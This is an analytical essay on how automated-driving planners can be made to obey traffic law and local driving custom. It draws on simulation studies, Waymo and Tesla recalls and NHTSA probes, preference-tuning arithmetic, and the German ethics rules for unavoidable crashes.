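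According to Smirnova and colleagues, the standard planners had no explicit access to the traffic rules. For the tuned version of PlanT-2, the researchers added signs, labelled by type, to the objects it receives. They also added a memory of the sign currently in force and its value, so that a speed limit still applies after the car has passed the sign. These additions and a new output for speed enlarged the network by only 0.4 per cent, but the sign inputs and memory supplied exactly the information that the test requires. The original PlanT-2 apparently had no categories for the new signs, so in the routing scenes it would have headed for the shorter road with no input showing that the road was closed. Its near-zero score there is hardly evidence that it had learned the law and disregarded it.

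To check whether the tuned planner used the signs, the researchers ran 580 of the test scenes with and without the signs' identities in its input. Removing the identities left the signs as unidentified objects.

| Type of rule | Success with sign identity | Success without it | Compliance with sign identity | Compliance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 55.5% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 18.5% |
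| Speed | 96.3% | 17.5% | 98.8% | 18.8% |
| Obstacles | 83.8% | 5.6% | 89.4% | 11.9% |
| Routing | 65.6% | 23.4% | 98.2% | 50.9% |
| All | 72.8% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 28.9% |

The tuned planner clearly depends on sign identity. At pedestrian crossings, it complied just as well without this information because the road markings and pedestrians indicate what to do. More surprisingly, it also avoided breaking the rule in half of the routing scenes without it. In training scenes with restrictions on the direction of travel, the suggested route always led down the forbidden road, so the planner may have learned to avoid the suggested route whenever any sign was nearby. Every routing scene in the test contains a restriction, so the test would not penalise this habit, though the habit would be a nuisance on an ordinary street.

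The absolute compliance rates in this comparison call for some caution. At the full test's violation rate of 3.4 per cent, 580 scenes should contain about 20 violations, but a compliance rate of 90.3 per cent implies about 56, far too many to be due to chance. But compliance at pedestrian crossings was higher here, at 100 per cent, than in the full test, at about 81 per cent. Smirnova and colleagues don't explain either difference. The drop in compliance when the signs are no longer identified is large enough to be credible despite these discrepancies.

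The whole drop still cannot be credited to information, with only the remainder credited to tuning. The original network had never learned what the new inputs meant, so adding them without training would have achieved little. A network that has learned to rely on an input also usually drives badly when that input is removed, perhaps worse than one that never had it. To separate the causes, the researchers would have had to tune another copy of PlanT-2 on the same examples without sign identity from the start. They also trained the planner to recover from positions up to a metre off course, which probably helps explain why its collision rate fell from 43.3 to 12.0 per cent.

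### Who supplied the lawful examples

Smirnova and colleagues also tested PlanT-2 with its network unchanged, adding hand-written constraints that had direct access to the rule in force. The success rate was 67.3 per cent, close to the 72.3 per cent from fine-tuning. CaRL with the same kind of constraints reached 80.0 per cent, the best result in the study. A planner that has not learned traffic law can therefore drive fairly lawfully if a written rule overrides it at the right moment.

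These constrained planners also produced the training examples. All eight drove every training scene, and for each scene the researchers kept up to two lawful drives that reached the destination, choosing them for speed and comfort. PlanT-2 learned to imitate four fifths of the resulting 36,828 trajectories, and the researchers used the rest to check its progress. Nobody rated or compared drives, and there was no reward model. The method is closest to distillation, with the constrained planners as the teachers. The legal knowledge came from the engineers who had written the rules. The study therefore supports post-training as a way to put written rules into a learned planner, but it did not test training on ratings.

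Several simplifications made the task easier than driving on a real road. Each scene tests one rule at a time, and the planner always receives the correct identity of the sign, so it never has to read a dirty or half-hidden one. The study covers only rules indicated by signs. The test maps were new to the planner, but the 29 types of scenario were not, so the results can't show whether it would obey a sign it had never trained on. The whole study ran in simulation, where other cars follow a simple formula.

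### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Evidence from roads lacks these simplifications but is much harder to interpret. The best-documented case is the behavior of Waymo's robotaxis around school buses. When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, the law generally requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

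By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during the hours the district wanted it to avoid. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service and instead announced a voluntary software recall.

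Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and of no collisions.

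In these cases the car had detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but then put a courtesy ahead of a legal duty. A test with one rule per scene, such as *TrafficSignBench*, could miss this kind of fault entirely, because it appears only when both rules apply. A change to one part of a system can also break lawful behaviour elsewhere. The courtesy feature existed before August but had caused no known trouble of this kind until the predictions changed.

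Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update also included other improvements around school buses. Waymo did not say whether it edited a written priority, retrained a network or did both, so the recall can't be treated as a test of fine-tuning.

Violations continued after the update. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then queried a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)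 by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's priorities seem to have been sound, but a person gave it false information. Tuning on better judgements of trajectories would not have prevented this violation unless it had taught the car to rely on its own cameras over the worker's answer.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

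The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the rate of violations stayed the same. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas the updated software had been on the road for almost a year when the query opened, so a much lower rate could still have produced more incidents. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA keeps the total count confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo told reporters that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. But citations are an incomplete measure, because a violation leads to one only if somebody records and reports it.

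Other Waymo recalls show the same mixture of causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. In July 2026, Waymo attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, to failing to recognise the zone, or to both. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 further incidents in closed freeway lanes from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo has responded by keeping its cars off freeways for now. The other recall announced that day concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

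### Red lights and Tesla's driving software

NHTSA is also investigating traffic violations by Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports describe cars that entered junctions against a red light or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. In six cases, a car ran a red light and then crashed into other vehicles.

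The reports don't point to a single cause. Some drivers complained that the car failed to detect the signal or displayed the wrong colour, which suggests that the planner lacked correct information. In at least some of the crashes, the car had apparently come to a complete stop and then set off while the light was still red. It may have misread the light, or its planner may have learned to set off for some other reason, such as movement in the next lane. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. NHTSA did not discuss how Tesla trains the software, so these reports can't show whether fine-tuning improved or worsened obedience to traffic law.

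Unlike Waymo's system, FSD requires a person to supervise it at all times, and that person remains legally responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is therefore looking particularly at whether the software acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to intervene.

The number of reports later rose to 80, including 62 complaints from drivers, according to EVMagz. NHTSA (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for some answers to 23 February 2026, after Tesla explained that a keyword search for traffic violations had returned many irrelevant records and that its staff still had 8,313 records to check by hand. In March the investigation was still at its preliminary stage, while NHTSA had moved a separate inquiry into FSD's performance in poor visibility to a more advanced stage, according to Electrek. NHTSA opened ten investigations between 23 October and 19 November 2026, but none was an upgrade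 of the traffic-violation case.

NHTSA has received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected if the allegation is true, and lists four reports and no crashes. Since 9 October, the agency has been considering whether to grant the petition. Granting it would open an investigation but would not establish that the allegation is true.

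### What it costs to show that violations are rare

A count of violations means little without the number of chances the cars had to commit them. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, the agency could estimate a violation rate and judge whether a period without violations was evidence that a fix had worked or just luck.

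Suppose a car breaks a rule with probability $p$ each time the rule applies, and the encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ encounters without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show that a car breaks the rule in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. One violation raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, and two raise it to about 63,000.

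*TrafficSignBench* is large by the standards of driving research but far too small to support such a claim about any one sign. If a planner obeyed a sign in all 200 of its test scenes, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 1.5 per cent. The 200 scenes consist of ten variations on each of 20 maps. If the planner always succeeded or failed on all ten variations of a map together, the test would contain only 20 independent encounters, and the bound would be 14 per cent.

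A large fleet can collect encounters much faster. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Education Week (2026), said the fleet encounters school buses "thousands" of times each week. If 3,000 of these encounters each week involved a bus with its signals on, ten weeks without a violation would be enough. But at a violation rate of one in 10,000, the same fleet would still pass a bus illegally about once every three weeks. The public might not accept that rate around children at a bus stop, even if human drivers do worse.

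The calculation assumes that someone would notice every violation. Cameras on a school bus can record cars that pass it, but most traffic rules have no comparable monitoring, and Tesla's unread records show how slowly people find violations when they have to search for them. Encounters also aren't fully independent, since the same cars may meet the same bus at the same stop every morning.

Software updates also make obedience harder to establish, because a clean record is evidence about the version that produced it and may not hold for the next. Waymo's August 2025 release shows that a change to the predictions can undo lawful behaviour that seemed settled. A company that fine-tunes its planner every month may replace each version before it has encountered a rarer situation, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, 30,000 times.

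Checking plans against formal rules while the car is driving, as in *SanDRA*, reduces the dependence on counting. These checks remove unlawful plans regardless of which version of the planner produced them, so most of the uncertainty shifts to whether the rules are complete and the car's information is correct. A check that required the car to remain stopped while a school bus had its signals on would have blocked the manoeuvre that led to the 2025 recall. It might not have helped in January, when the car sent a query about whether the signals were on and received the wrong answer.

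## Where local driving custom and the law disagree

Formal checks suit duties that the law spells out, such as staying stopped for a school bus. Learning from people is best suited to custom, because engineers have no written rule to turn into a formula, and a formula that fits one town may not fit the next town, or the same town ten years later. Local drivers follow the custom every day, so recordings of their driving and the ratings they give reflect it.

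The same recordings contain many traffic violations. Many American drivers roll through stop signs as habitually as they let others merge, and a rater who drives that way may give both behaviors full marks.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla first programmed this custom in by hand. A version of its FSD test software let cars pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* states that the function worked only if the owner had switched it on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022 Tesla recalled the cars, up to 53,822 by NHTSA's count, and removed the function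 with a software update.

Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saw "no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and nobody was around. That is about the strongest argument for a rolling stop. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids selling vehicles with defects that pose a safety risk. One reason to side with NHTSA is that Musk's conditions depend on what the car has detected. A full stop helps most when a driver has overlooked someone, and a car that skips the stop whenever it detects nobody loses that protection when it has missed a person.

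A second recall a year later covered 362,758 vehicles. Among other faults, the cars made incomplete stops and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

A planner that learns from video can relearn a habit after engineers delete the hand-written function that produced it. By early 2023 Tesla's neural planner project had analysed 10 million frames from customers' cars, according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk quoted in *From Elon Musk, the book* (Greenspun, 2023). People graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Tesla then trained the planner on those clips, so it used human judgement of driving to choose what the planner should imitate. The standard also puts the passenger's satisfaction first, and a passenger may give five stars to a driver who rolls through an empty junction.

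When Musk demonstrated Tesla's learned planner in 2023, his colleague Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs, according to InsideEVs. Notebookcheck reports that Musk put the share at barely 5 per cent. Musk also said that Tesla had specially trained the planner to obey stop signs because regulators insisted, but at one sign the car slowed but did not stop, and drove over the painted line. Remarks at a demonstration are weak evidence, but these suggest that ordinary driving recordings had not taught the planner to stop.

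Correcting this habit with preferences alone would be hard, according to the tuning formula. Suppose a base model stops fully 0.5 per cent of the time, at odds of 1 to 199, and four raters in five prefer a full stop. For the planner to stop fully 99 per cent of the time, the odds of a full stop must rise by a factor of about 19,700, which requires a $\beta$ of about 0.14. Tuning that strong would also amplify any errors in the reward model. Choosing lawful examples to imitate seems safer. Engineers would have to search two million recorded stops to find 10,000 full ones, but a computer can do most of the search using the car's speed and position.

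### Mandatory rules and learned custom together

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, give law and custom different standing in the same planner. Engineers write the mandatory rules, which define the lawful actions in each situation, and a network trained on examples of driving predicts the customary ones. If the planner picks an unlawful action, the system carries out the nearest lawful one instead. The planner may depart from custom, but doing so damages its "reputation", a number $w$ between 0 and 1 that changes at every step:

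$$w_{t+1}=\min\big\{\,w_t+\alpha\,(e^{w_t}-1)+0.001,\ \ \delta_t\,\big\}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is 1 if the chosen action is both lawful and customary. It falls as the action moves away from either standard, reaching 0 at a difference of 1 km/h in the driving test. A breach therefore lowers the reputation at once, while recovery is gradual, and slower if $\alpha$ is small. Reputation scales the planner's rewards. At $w=0.3$, the planner receives 30 per cent of any positive reward, and its penalties are 70 per cent larger.

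The researchers tested this at a simulated junction where the planner had to give way to a crossing vehicle but earned more reward for going faster.

| Norms used in training | Time to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | about 15 s | Accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | about 16 s | Accelerates normally, then crosses without giving way |
| Both | about 22.5 s | Waits, then crosses |
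| Simulated human drivers | 21.7 to 22.5 s | Wait, then cross |

Under both kinds of norm, a statistical test could not distinguish the planner's driving from that of the simulated humans. This result depended on how quickly the planner could regain its reputation. When full recovery took 1.5 seconds instead of 4.5, the planner crossed in about 20 seconds, faster than the human range.

The test supports the division of labour, but the custom in it was very simple. Varys and colleagues generated the "human" drives with a standard car-following formula, so the network learned little more than how quickly people speed up and slow down. They switched off crash detection for the version with learned norms only, which removed a check that could have made it wait. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a rude habit from a polite one if both are lawful and both appear in the data.

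Rolling stops create another difficulty when the law requires a speed of zero at the line but the network has learned that drivers pass it at 5 to 9 km/h. Any speed the planner chooses then differs from at least one of the two standards by more than 1 km/h, so the reputation drops to zero. The car still stops, because the system replaces any unlawful action, but training treats the lawful stop as a breach of custom. Engineers could avoid this by using the written rules to remove unlawful driving from the recordings before the network learns custom from them.

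### Turning custom into principles

Some driving customs may be easier to write down than they seem. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a computer game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing point. Players could change only their speed. Each began with 50 points and lost some for every moment spent speeding up or slowing down, and whoever crossed first gained 50. A collision wiped out both scores and carried a penalty of 100 points for the car and 150 for the pedestrian. Across 3,456 games between people, the researchers found three principles that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones.

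In good games, the outcome became predictable early. The researchers measured this with entropy:

$$h=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where the $p_i$ are the estimated chances that the car goes first, the pedestrian goes first, or they collide. If all three are equally likely, $h$ is 1.58. If one has a 90 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent each, it is 0.57. Good pairs also took complementary roles, with one player claiming priority while the other gave way. Finally, players recognised who had the advantage, for example by being closer or faster, and that player usually went first.

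The researchers put these principles into instructions for language models. Because the models respond too slowly to play live, the researchers trained small networks to copy one model's decisions and tested them in games with 24 new people, who played 72 games each. With the principles, the combined score of network and human was nearly four times as high as with a plain description of the game. It was 43 per cent higher than the average for pairs of people, and 12 per cent higher than with an instruction to put avoiding collisions first.

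Networks trained to imitate human players did worse than the network with the principles when the programs played one another. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its training games included no recoveries from a bad start. A planner trained only on five-star driving could have the same problem. But the study did not compare the principles with tuning on ratings, so it doesn't show that ratings would have failed.

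The game also had no traffic law, which matters most for the third principle. The researchers' instructions made the car somewhat more assertive and the pedestrian more cautious because the car lost fewer points in a collision. Human players behaved similarly, and the car tended to go first even from an equal start. This custom helps two strangers avoid a collision, but it gives priority to whoever would lose less in one, whereas the law commonly gives priority to the pedestrian at a marked crossing. A planner that learned the custom from people would coordinate smoothly with pedestrians partly by relying on their fear of being hit.

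### What pooled ratings describe

Custom is also hard to learn when raters follow different customs. Suppose 60 per cent of the labels come from people who prefer an assertive merge to a patient one 90 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent come from people who prefer it 10 per cent of the time. The pooled preference is

$$0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.1=0.58$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 58% preference rate corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.58/0.42)\approx 0.32$. Taken separately, the first and second groups would have gaps of 2.20 and −2.20. The pooled gap of 0.32 represents a weak preference that nobody in the pool has.

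How the car then merges depends on settings that engineers may have chosen for other reasons. If the base model makes both merges equally often, tuning at $\beta=1$ makes the car merge assertively 58 per cent of the time, so other drivers could hardly predict what it would do. At $\beta=0.1$ it merges assertively 96 per cent of the time, and the minority's votes have almost no effect. A planner that always follows its most probable trajectory would merge assertively every time at either setting.

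Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that when one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the pooled reward ranks all the options as that group does. With two options, the threshold is half. So the result can depend on who signs up as a rater.

Mixing demonstrations of different driving styles causes similar problems. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) trained a planner for a simulated junction on equal parts selfish, considerate and self-sacrificing driving. The method infers a reward from the demonstrations instead of copying them directly. Koev then added a term that steered the planner towards a chosen balance between its own progress and its effect on others.

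| Training on the same mixed data | Arrived | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chosen balance | 24% | 18% | 58% |
| Selfish | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| Considerate | 46% | 23% | 32% |
| Self-sacrificing | 1% | 11% | 88% |

The planner hesitated and usually failed to get across when no balance was chosen. Choosing one made it more decisive, except at the self-sacrificing setting, where it hardly drove. None of these planners is fit for road use, and all the demonstrations came from simulated drivers. The approach is useful because it expresses the balance as a number that a regulator can inspect, although someone still has to choose that number.

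### Separate models, or only what raters share

Ullrich and colleagues propose a reward model for each country, which would help if the two groups of raters lived in different places. Separate models are less attractive if the groups live in the same city, because a passenger who likes assertive merging could choose the assertive model, but the driver who has to brake for that passenger's car would have no say.

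Lin and Brown instead try to keep only what all raters share. Their method groups raters by the pattern of their answers and learns a separate behaviour for each group. For a new task, a second network can only switch between these behaviours. If every group avoids danger, all the behaviours should be safe, and the network can pursue the task without a separate safety reward. In six simulated control tasks, two versions of the method cut safety violations by 97 and 98 per cent compared with training on the task alone, while earning over 90 per cent of the reward of a method that knew the true safety rule. Adding a pooled reward to the task reward, with equal weights, cut violations by 95 per cent but earned only 82 per cent of that method's reward. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the new method lost almost nothing, while the pooled one lost considerably more.

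The tasks involved simple simulated robots, and a formula generated the preferences. The more serious problem for driving is the assumption that what raters share is good. This is plausible for avoiding collisions, but agreement among raters can't separate law from custom where nearly everyone breaks the law. If raters from every group roll through stop signs, the shared part of their preferences will include rolling, and the minority who stop fully will appear to have an unusual personal taste.

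### Moving a planner to another country

Studies that move planners between countries show how much planners must adapt, though mostly to the shape of the roads. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner by imitation in Boston and tested it in simulation in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its destination 42 per cent of the time. They then let copies of the planner drive among one another on Singapore's map, with suitable speed limits and traffic density. They rewarded the planner only for arriving, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and penalised it for departing from its original driving. Success rose to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on when they stopped training. A planner trained by imitation on 3,200 Singapore recordings succeeded 55 per cent of the time.

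Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving it fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent of drives, while those involving a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. *RoCA* (2025) shows the same weakness in a different planner, whose planned turns in Boston and Singapore lead off the drivable area. So a foreign planner's first problem is following the shape of the road, and engineers can fix much of that with a map, without local raters.

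This is weak evidence about custom. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a map alone can't easily capture local driving culture. Since every car in the training traffic was a copy of the same planner, training could produce conventions that no Singaporean driver follows. The adapted planner resembled Singapore's recorded drivers more closely than the imitation planner did, with realism scores of about 0.76 and 0.70. But the score combines speed, distances and road position, so it can't show whether the planner had learned how people there give way.

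Ullrich and colleagues would tune a planner for each country, but evidence from Japan suggests that a country can be too large a unit. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li and colleagues gave a planner separate add-on networks for four training areas and tested it on three new maps in one prefecture. With the add-on from the nearest area, its average sideways offset was under 5 metres on two maps and 32 metres on the third, an open park. Choosing the best add-on for every scene would have reduced the average offset by only 0.9 metres, but in a separate comparison, tuning on 20 local scenes reduced it by more than 40 per cent. In a dense urban district whose nearest training area was Hongo, the Hongo add-on did worst of the four.

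Offset measures road layout rather than driving custom, so these results don't show where one custom ends and another begins. But they are evidence against assuming that nearby places, or places in the same country, need the same planner. It would make sense to switch legal rules at the border and to learn custom for each set of roads where drivers share it, which might be part of a city or a type of road across several countries.

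### Fitting in or obeying

The argument for following local custom is mainly about safety. Drivers predict one another from habit, so a car that ignores local habits may surprise them. If 99 drivers in 100 roll through a stop sign, the driver behind an automated car may not expect it to stop. One of Suryana and colleagues' experts made the same point about speed. Yang, Liu and colleagues' results support the general idea that predictability prevents collisions.

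But the law creates expectations too, and only those can be looked up by a visitor, a child and a new driver alike. A driver who sees a stop sign has at least been warned that the car ahead may stop. A car that obeys the law may also be less unusual than people suppose. Most vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' German recordings kept to the speed limit. A lawful car would stand out at American stop signs if Tesla's figures are anywhere near right, but the result would be a few seconds' delay and some impatience from the drivers behind.

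A driver who rolls through a junction commits a single lapse, but a manufacturer that permits rolling stops makes that decision for every car it has sold. Drivers set the custom, while a full stop benefits other people, such as a pedestrian the car has failed to detect. If rolling stops are harmless under strict conditions, a legislature can permit them. Teslarati reported that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits such as creeping at stop signs. Legislators and safety officials are better placed to settle the question than a labelling office.

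A car should follow the law where the law is clear, and local custom where the law leaves a choice, as it does for most merging. The hard cases are those where obeying the law would be dangerous, such as keeping to the speed limit while much faster traffic closes in from behind. A ranked rulebook can allow for these cases by placing collision avoidance above the speed limit. This is narrower than letting the car drive as others do, because it must have a safety reason each time it speeds.

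Automated cars will also change the customs they are meant to learn. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), simulated pedestrians behaved quite differently after further training in traffic that was lighter, slower and much more likely to yield. All three conditions changed together, so the result can't be attributed to yielding alone. Still, real pedestrians would probably start to rely on cars that always stopped, and ratings collected before those cars arrived would then describe a custom that people had begun to abandon.

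## Whether ethical judgement can be learned from raters

A survey of local drivers can establish what the custom is, but not whether it is right. For example, most drivers in a town may think it acceptable to squeeze past cyclists, and they may be wrong.

On one view, a planner's ethics should reflect what people judge to be right, because everyone on the road lives with the results and a company that ignored public opinion would be imposing its own. On another view, a planner should follow principles that someone has justified in public, even where raters disagree with them. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, agrees that the public must broadly accept a car's values, but argues that a collective judgement in favour of an immoral principle would be no reason to adopt it. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, stands between the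 two views. Because people disagree deeply about morality, he calls for a political compromise that they can live with, which takes more than counting their intuitions.

### What people say they want

The best-known surveys are about unavoidable crashes. In one case from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), a car can either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) summarises the results. Participants overwhelmingly thought the car should minimise the loss of life, but they were much less willing to buy such a car. Their approval also fell when they imagined a colleague or a relative in the car with them. A company may therefore train a different planner if it asks raters to imagine themselves as pedestrians rather than passengers.

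*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected far more answers. Visitors to its website made 40 million decisions about whom an automated car should spare, in ten languages and from 233 countries and territories. According to MIT News, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. The researchers found three clusters of countries with different patterns. The preference for the young was weaker in an "eastern" cluster, which includes many Asian countries, and Robohub reports that it was stronger in a "southern" one. People in all three clusters moderately preferred to spare law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers.

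Ullrich and colleagues' reward models for each country could learn such differences easily. But some of these preferences may come from how the question is asked. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people appear to want lives treated unequally because they are made to choose between two victims. Their own studies, which used a revised format, contradict the idea that people want this.

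Preference pairs for tuning also make raters choose between two options. Suppose 90 of 100 raters think age should make no difference and pick at random when they have to choose, while the other ten always spare the younger person. The younger person then wins by 55 votes to 45, which gives a reward gap of 0.20 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the base model had no preference, a tuned planner that always follows its most probable trajectory would spare the younger person every time, even though 90% of raters think age should make no difference. Those raters could express their view if they were allowed to answer "it should make no difference".

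### What the German rules exclude

The German government asked an Ethics Commission to work out principles. Its 14 members, chaired by a former constitutional judge, included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, two car company executives and the head of a consumer federation. They agreed on 20 rules, published in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). A car that can't avoid causing harm must put human life before animals and property. It must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it must not offset victims against one another. One rule also bars self-learning systems that would undermine the others, so a manufacturer couldn't excuse a breach by citing its raters' judgements.

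The Commission thought that programming a car to injure as few people as possible could be justifiable if this lowered everyone's risk equally. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so the policy is in the interest even of those it eventually harms. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which also harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand. But the Commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, and its members couldn't agree about cases where everyone involved is already in danger.

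The Commission also held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves, and that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. Those two principles don't settle the Commission's example of a car on a hillside road that comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. It thought nobody could program an ethically unquestionable answer to such a case.

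Part of this is now law in Germany. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as amended in May 2026, requires driverless cars in approved areas to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system has to choose between damaging different things that the law protects, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not give them any further weight based on personal characteristics. The section doesn't repeat the ban on offsetting victims or specify whether the car should save the larger number.

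| Preference in the Moral Machine | Ethics Commission | Section 1e |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | Required | Required |
| Many people over few | Sometimes justifiable as a general policy | Not addressed directly |
| Young over old | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers | Not addressed directly | Unclear, since conduct may not be a personal characteristic |

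So a German planner is not allowed to learn one of the three strongest preferences in the largest survey on the subject. Keeping it out takes care, because the planner still needs to estimate pedestrians' ages from its cameras. A child is more likely than an adult to run into the road, so the car should slow down more for a child. Section 1e permits this use of age to predict behaviour, because it bars weighting by age only when the car must endanger one life or another. But a network trained by raters to be more cautious around children might also favour them in such an emergency. Engineers could check by simulating the same emergency twice, with the adult and the child swapped, and seeing whether the car still steers the same way.

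Section 1e also limits what a planner may decide about breaking the law. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, the car must stop in a safe place and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. In such cases the Act relies on a person's judgement of the actual scene, whereas top-down alignment would rely on raters' earlier judgements of similar scenes.

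### A planner tuned on two people's ethics

*The Ethical Decision Head*, a study from Stony Brook University in August 2026, trained a planner directly on ethical judgements. The planner takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, and it can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. It receives 40 numbers that describe the scene, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each of the three paths. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. They used a codebook to identify the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians in each scenario. That action was to stay on course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40.

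Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, chose the more ethically appropriate trajectory from each pair they were shown. The researchers trained a reward model on their choices. Its score made up 70 per cent of the planner's reward by weight, and fixed safety constraints made up the rest. After two million steps of reinforcement learning, the planner agreed with the codebook in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When the researchers trained the planner without human feedback, on the simulated environment's own reward, agreement peaked at 90.3 per cent.

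They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the planner faithfully learned this preference, and so learned ethics "as humans live it". A failed reward model explains the results at least as well as this interpretation does.

The tuned planner never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios. Swerving left was correct in half of them, so its overall score could not exceed 50 per cent, and a program that always swerved left would have agreed with the codebook more often. The main evidence for self-sacrifice is that the planner departed from casualty minimisation in about half of the scenarios, but a planner that had merely lost the ability to swerve left would do the same, whatever its raters valued.

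The test score supports the same conclusion. An agreement rate of 42.5 per cent is 17 scenarios out of 40. If the test set had the same mix as the full set, swerving left was correct in 20 scenarios, and the planner chose correctly in 17 of the other 20. So when the correct action was one it still used, it hit the fewest pedestrians 85 per cent of the time. A planner that had learned to prioritise something other than casualties would probably have made more mistakes in those scenarios.

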